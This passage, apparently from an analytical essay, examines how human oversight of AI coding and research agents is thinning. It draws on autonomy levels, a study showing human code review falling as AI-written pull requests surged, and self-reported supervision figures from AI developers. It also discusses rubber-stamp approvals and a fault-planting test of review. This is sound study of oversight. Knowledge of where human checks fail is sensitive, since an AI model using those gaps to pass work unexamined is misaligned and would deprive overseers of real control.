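*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these levels to rate the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, and traces the idea to Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale. The new scale covers the conversation between user and agent in more detail than the old one, but it still assigns a single level to a whole task. A programmer might plan a change with an agent, as at level 2, then let it edit files with hardly any approval, as at level 4.

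Feng and colleagues argue that designers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent can still ask the user before each step. Better machines therefore need not leave people with less to do, although an employer who pays for the user's time will often prefer more autonomy.

The proposed test partly undermines the distinction between an agent's ability and the autonomy its developer gives it. An evaluator first runs the agent without a user and classes it as level 5 if it reaches a set pass mark. If it fails, the evaluator adds user approvals, then advice, and so on until it passes. The test therefore measures the least help the agent needs, which depends heavily on its ability. It might misclassify an agent that could do the whole task alone but was designed to consult the user.

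At level 4, where users approve actions, Feng and colleagues ask how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping", in which users approve without thinking. Software companies now have a good deal of experience with this arrangement.

### What happened to code review

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

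The company reached that point in ten months. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI. The tools may not account for all of the increase. The main estimate by He and colleagues, which adjusts for changes that affected the whole company each month, was that AI use had multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

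The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle on average.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 by the end of the year. On these figures, the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99, while the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. Reviewers therefore did somewhat more careful work in total, but it covered a much smaller share of the code. Most of the additional reviews were approvals without comment.

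He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, and after submitting an AI-written change they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. These measures are crude because they would miss a security hole that nobody has found yet, or code that works today but that no employee understands well enough to alter. The company gave its staff unlimited access to AI tools and had many new programs, where the gains were largest, so other companies may see a smaller increase in output and less pressure on reviewers.

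Review fell for human-written code as well as AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and found that those labelled as AI-written were just as likely as the others to get a human review, and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to completion. The likelier cause of the fall is that everyone had more to review.

Data from elsewhere are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for those that did was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared once the analysis gave each contributor a suitable weight. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30 per cent, but it was already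 only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI cannot explain all of the difference between these contributors and the rest.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found less scrutiny in open-source projects, where most pull requests people made with AI closed without an explicit review. Two-thirds of these came from contributors who owned none of the code they were changing, and their changes went through faster than those of core members. This is worrying only if the changes were comparable, since a small correction to a manual needs less review than a change to a password system.

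### Research work at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI developers also use agents for their own research, and two companies have published self-reported figures on how much people are still involved.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successful four- to eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention.

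In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading, so outsiders have reason to want people to check a sample of the ratings.

The two figures measure different things, so they cannot be used to compare how much the companies rely on their staff. OpenAI's figure is more informative about what people contribute, because an agent that needed help would presumably have done worse without it. But an intervention might mean rescuing a failed experiment or just granting access to a file. "Supervision" could describe anything from level 3 to level 5 of the Feng scheme. Such figures would be much more useful if companies also reported how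 often a person changed the result and whether the change was right.

### Has the reviewer become a filter?

Code reviewers have more freedom than the user of Woods's imaginary consultant. They can ask for changes, run the program, question the author and undo a change that turns out badly. At He and colleagues' company, people wrote comments on about a fifth of all pull requests, so many reviewers evidently still used this freedom.

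The silent approvals look more like the filter Woods described. In the filtering formula, a reviewer who approves everything rejects no answers, right or wrong, so the pair does exactly as well as the machine alone. But a reviewer who approves a change silently may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong. The automated reviewers may also have already caught some of the faults that people used to catch.

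Woods expected people to give in because the consequences for them of a mistaken override would be too serious, whereas the developers seem to approve changes because they lack time. A reviewer with twice as many changes to read has the authority to reject any of them but cannot examine them all. If the employer still holds the reviewer responsible for faults in the code, the reviewer is in a double bind that more authority would not remove.

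Sorkin and Woods's analysis of busy operators suggests that reviewers should spend most of their attention on the riskiest changes, and MASAI applies much the same idea to cancer screening in Sweden. According to He and colleagues, companies should decide in advance which changes may go through without a human review. The safety of such a rule would be harder to check than that of the Swedish screening, because no register exists of the faults that reviewers have missed. In Sweden, a cancer registry eventually showed which women had cancer after a clear scan.

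A company could run a small test of how much human approval adds to automated review by planting known faults in a sample of code changes, then removing any that got through before the code reached customers. If the automated reviewers caught 80 per cent of the faults alone and 81 per cent with people approving afterwards, most of the human approvals would be a formality. If people raised the figure to 95 per cent, the company would have good reason to hire more reviewers or write less code.
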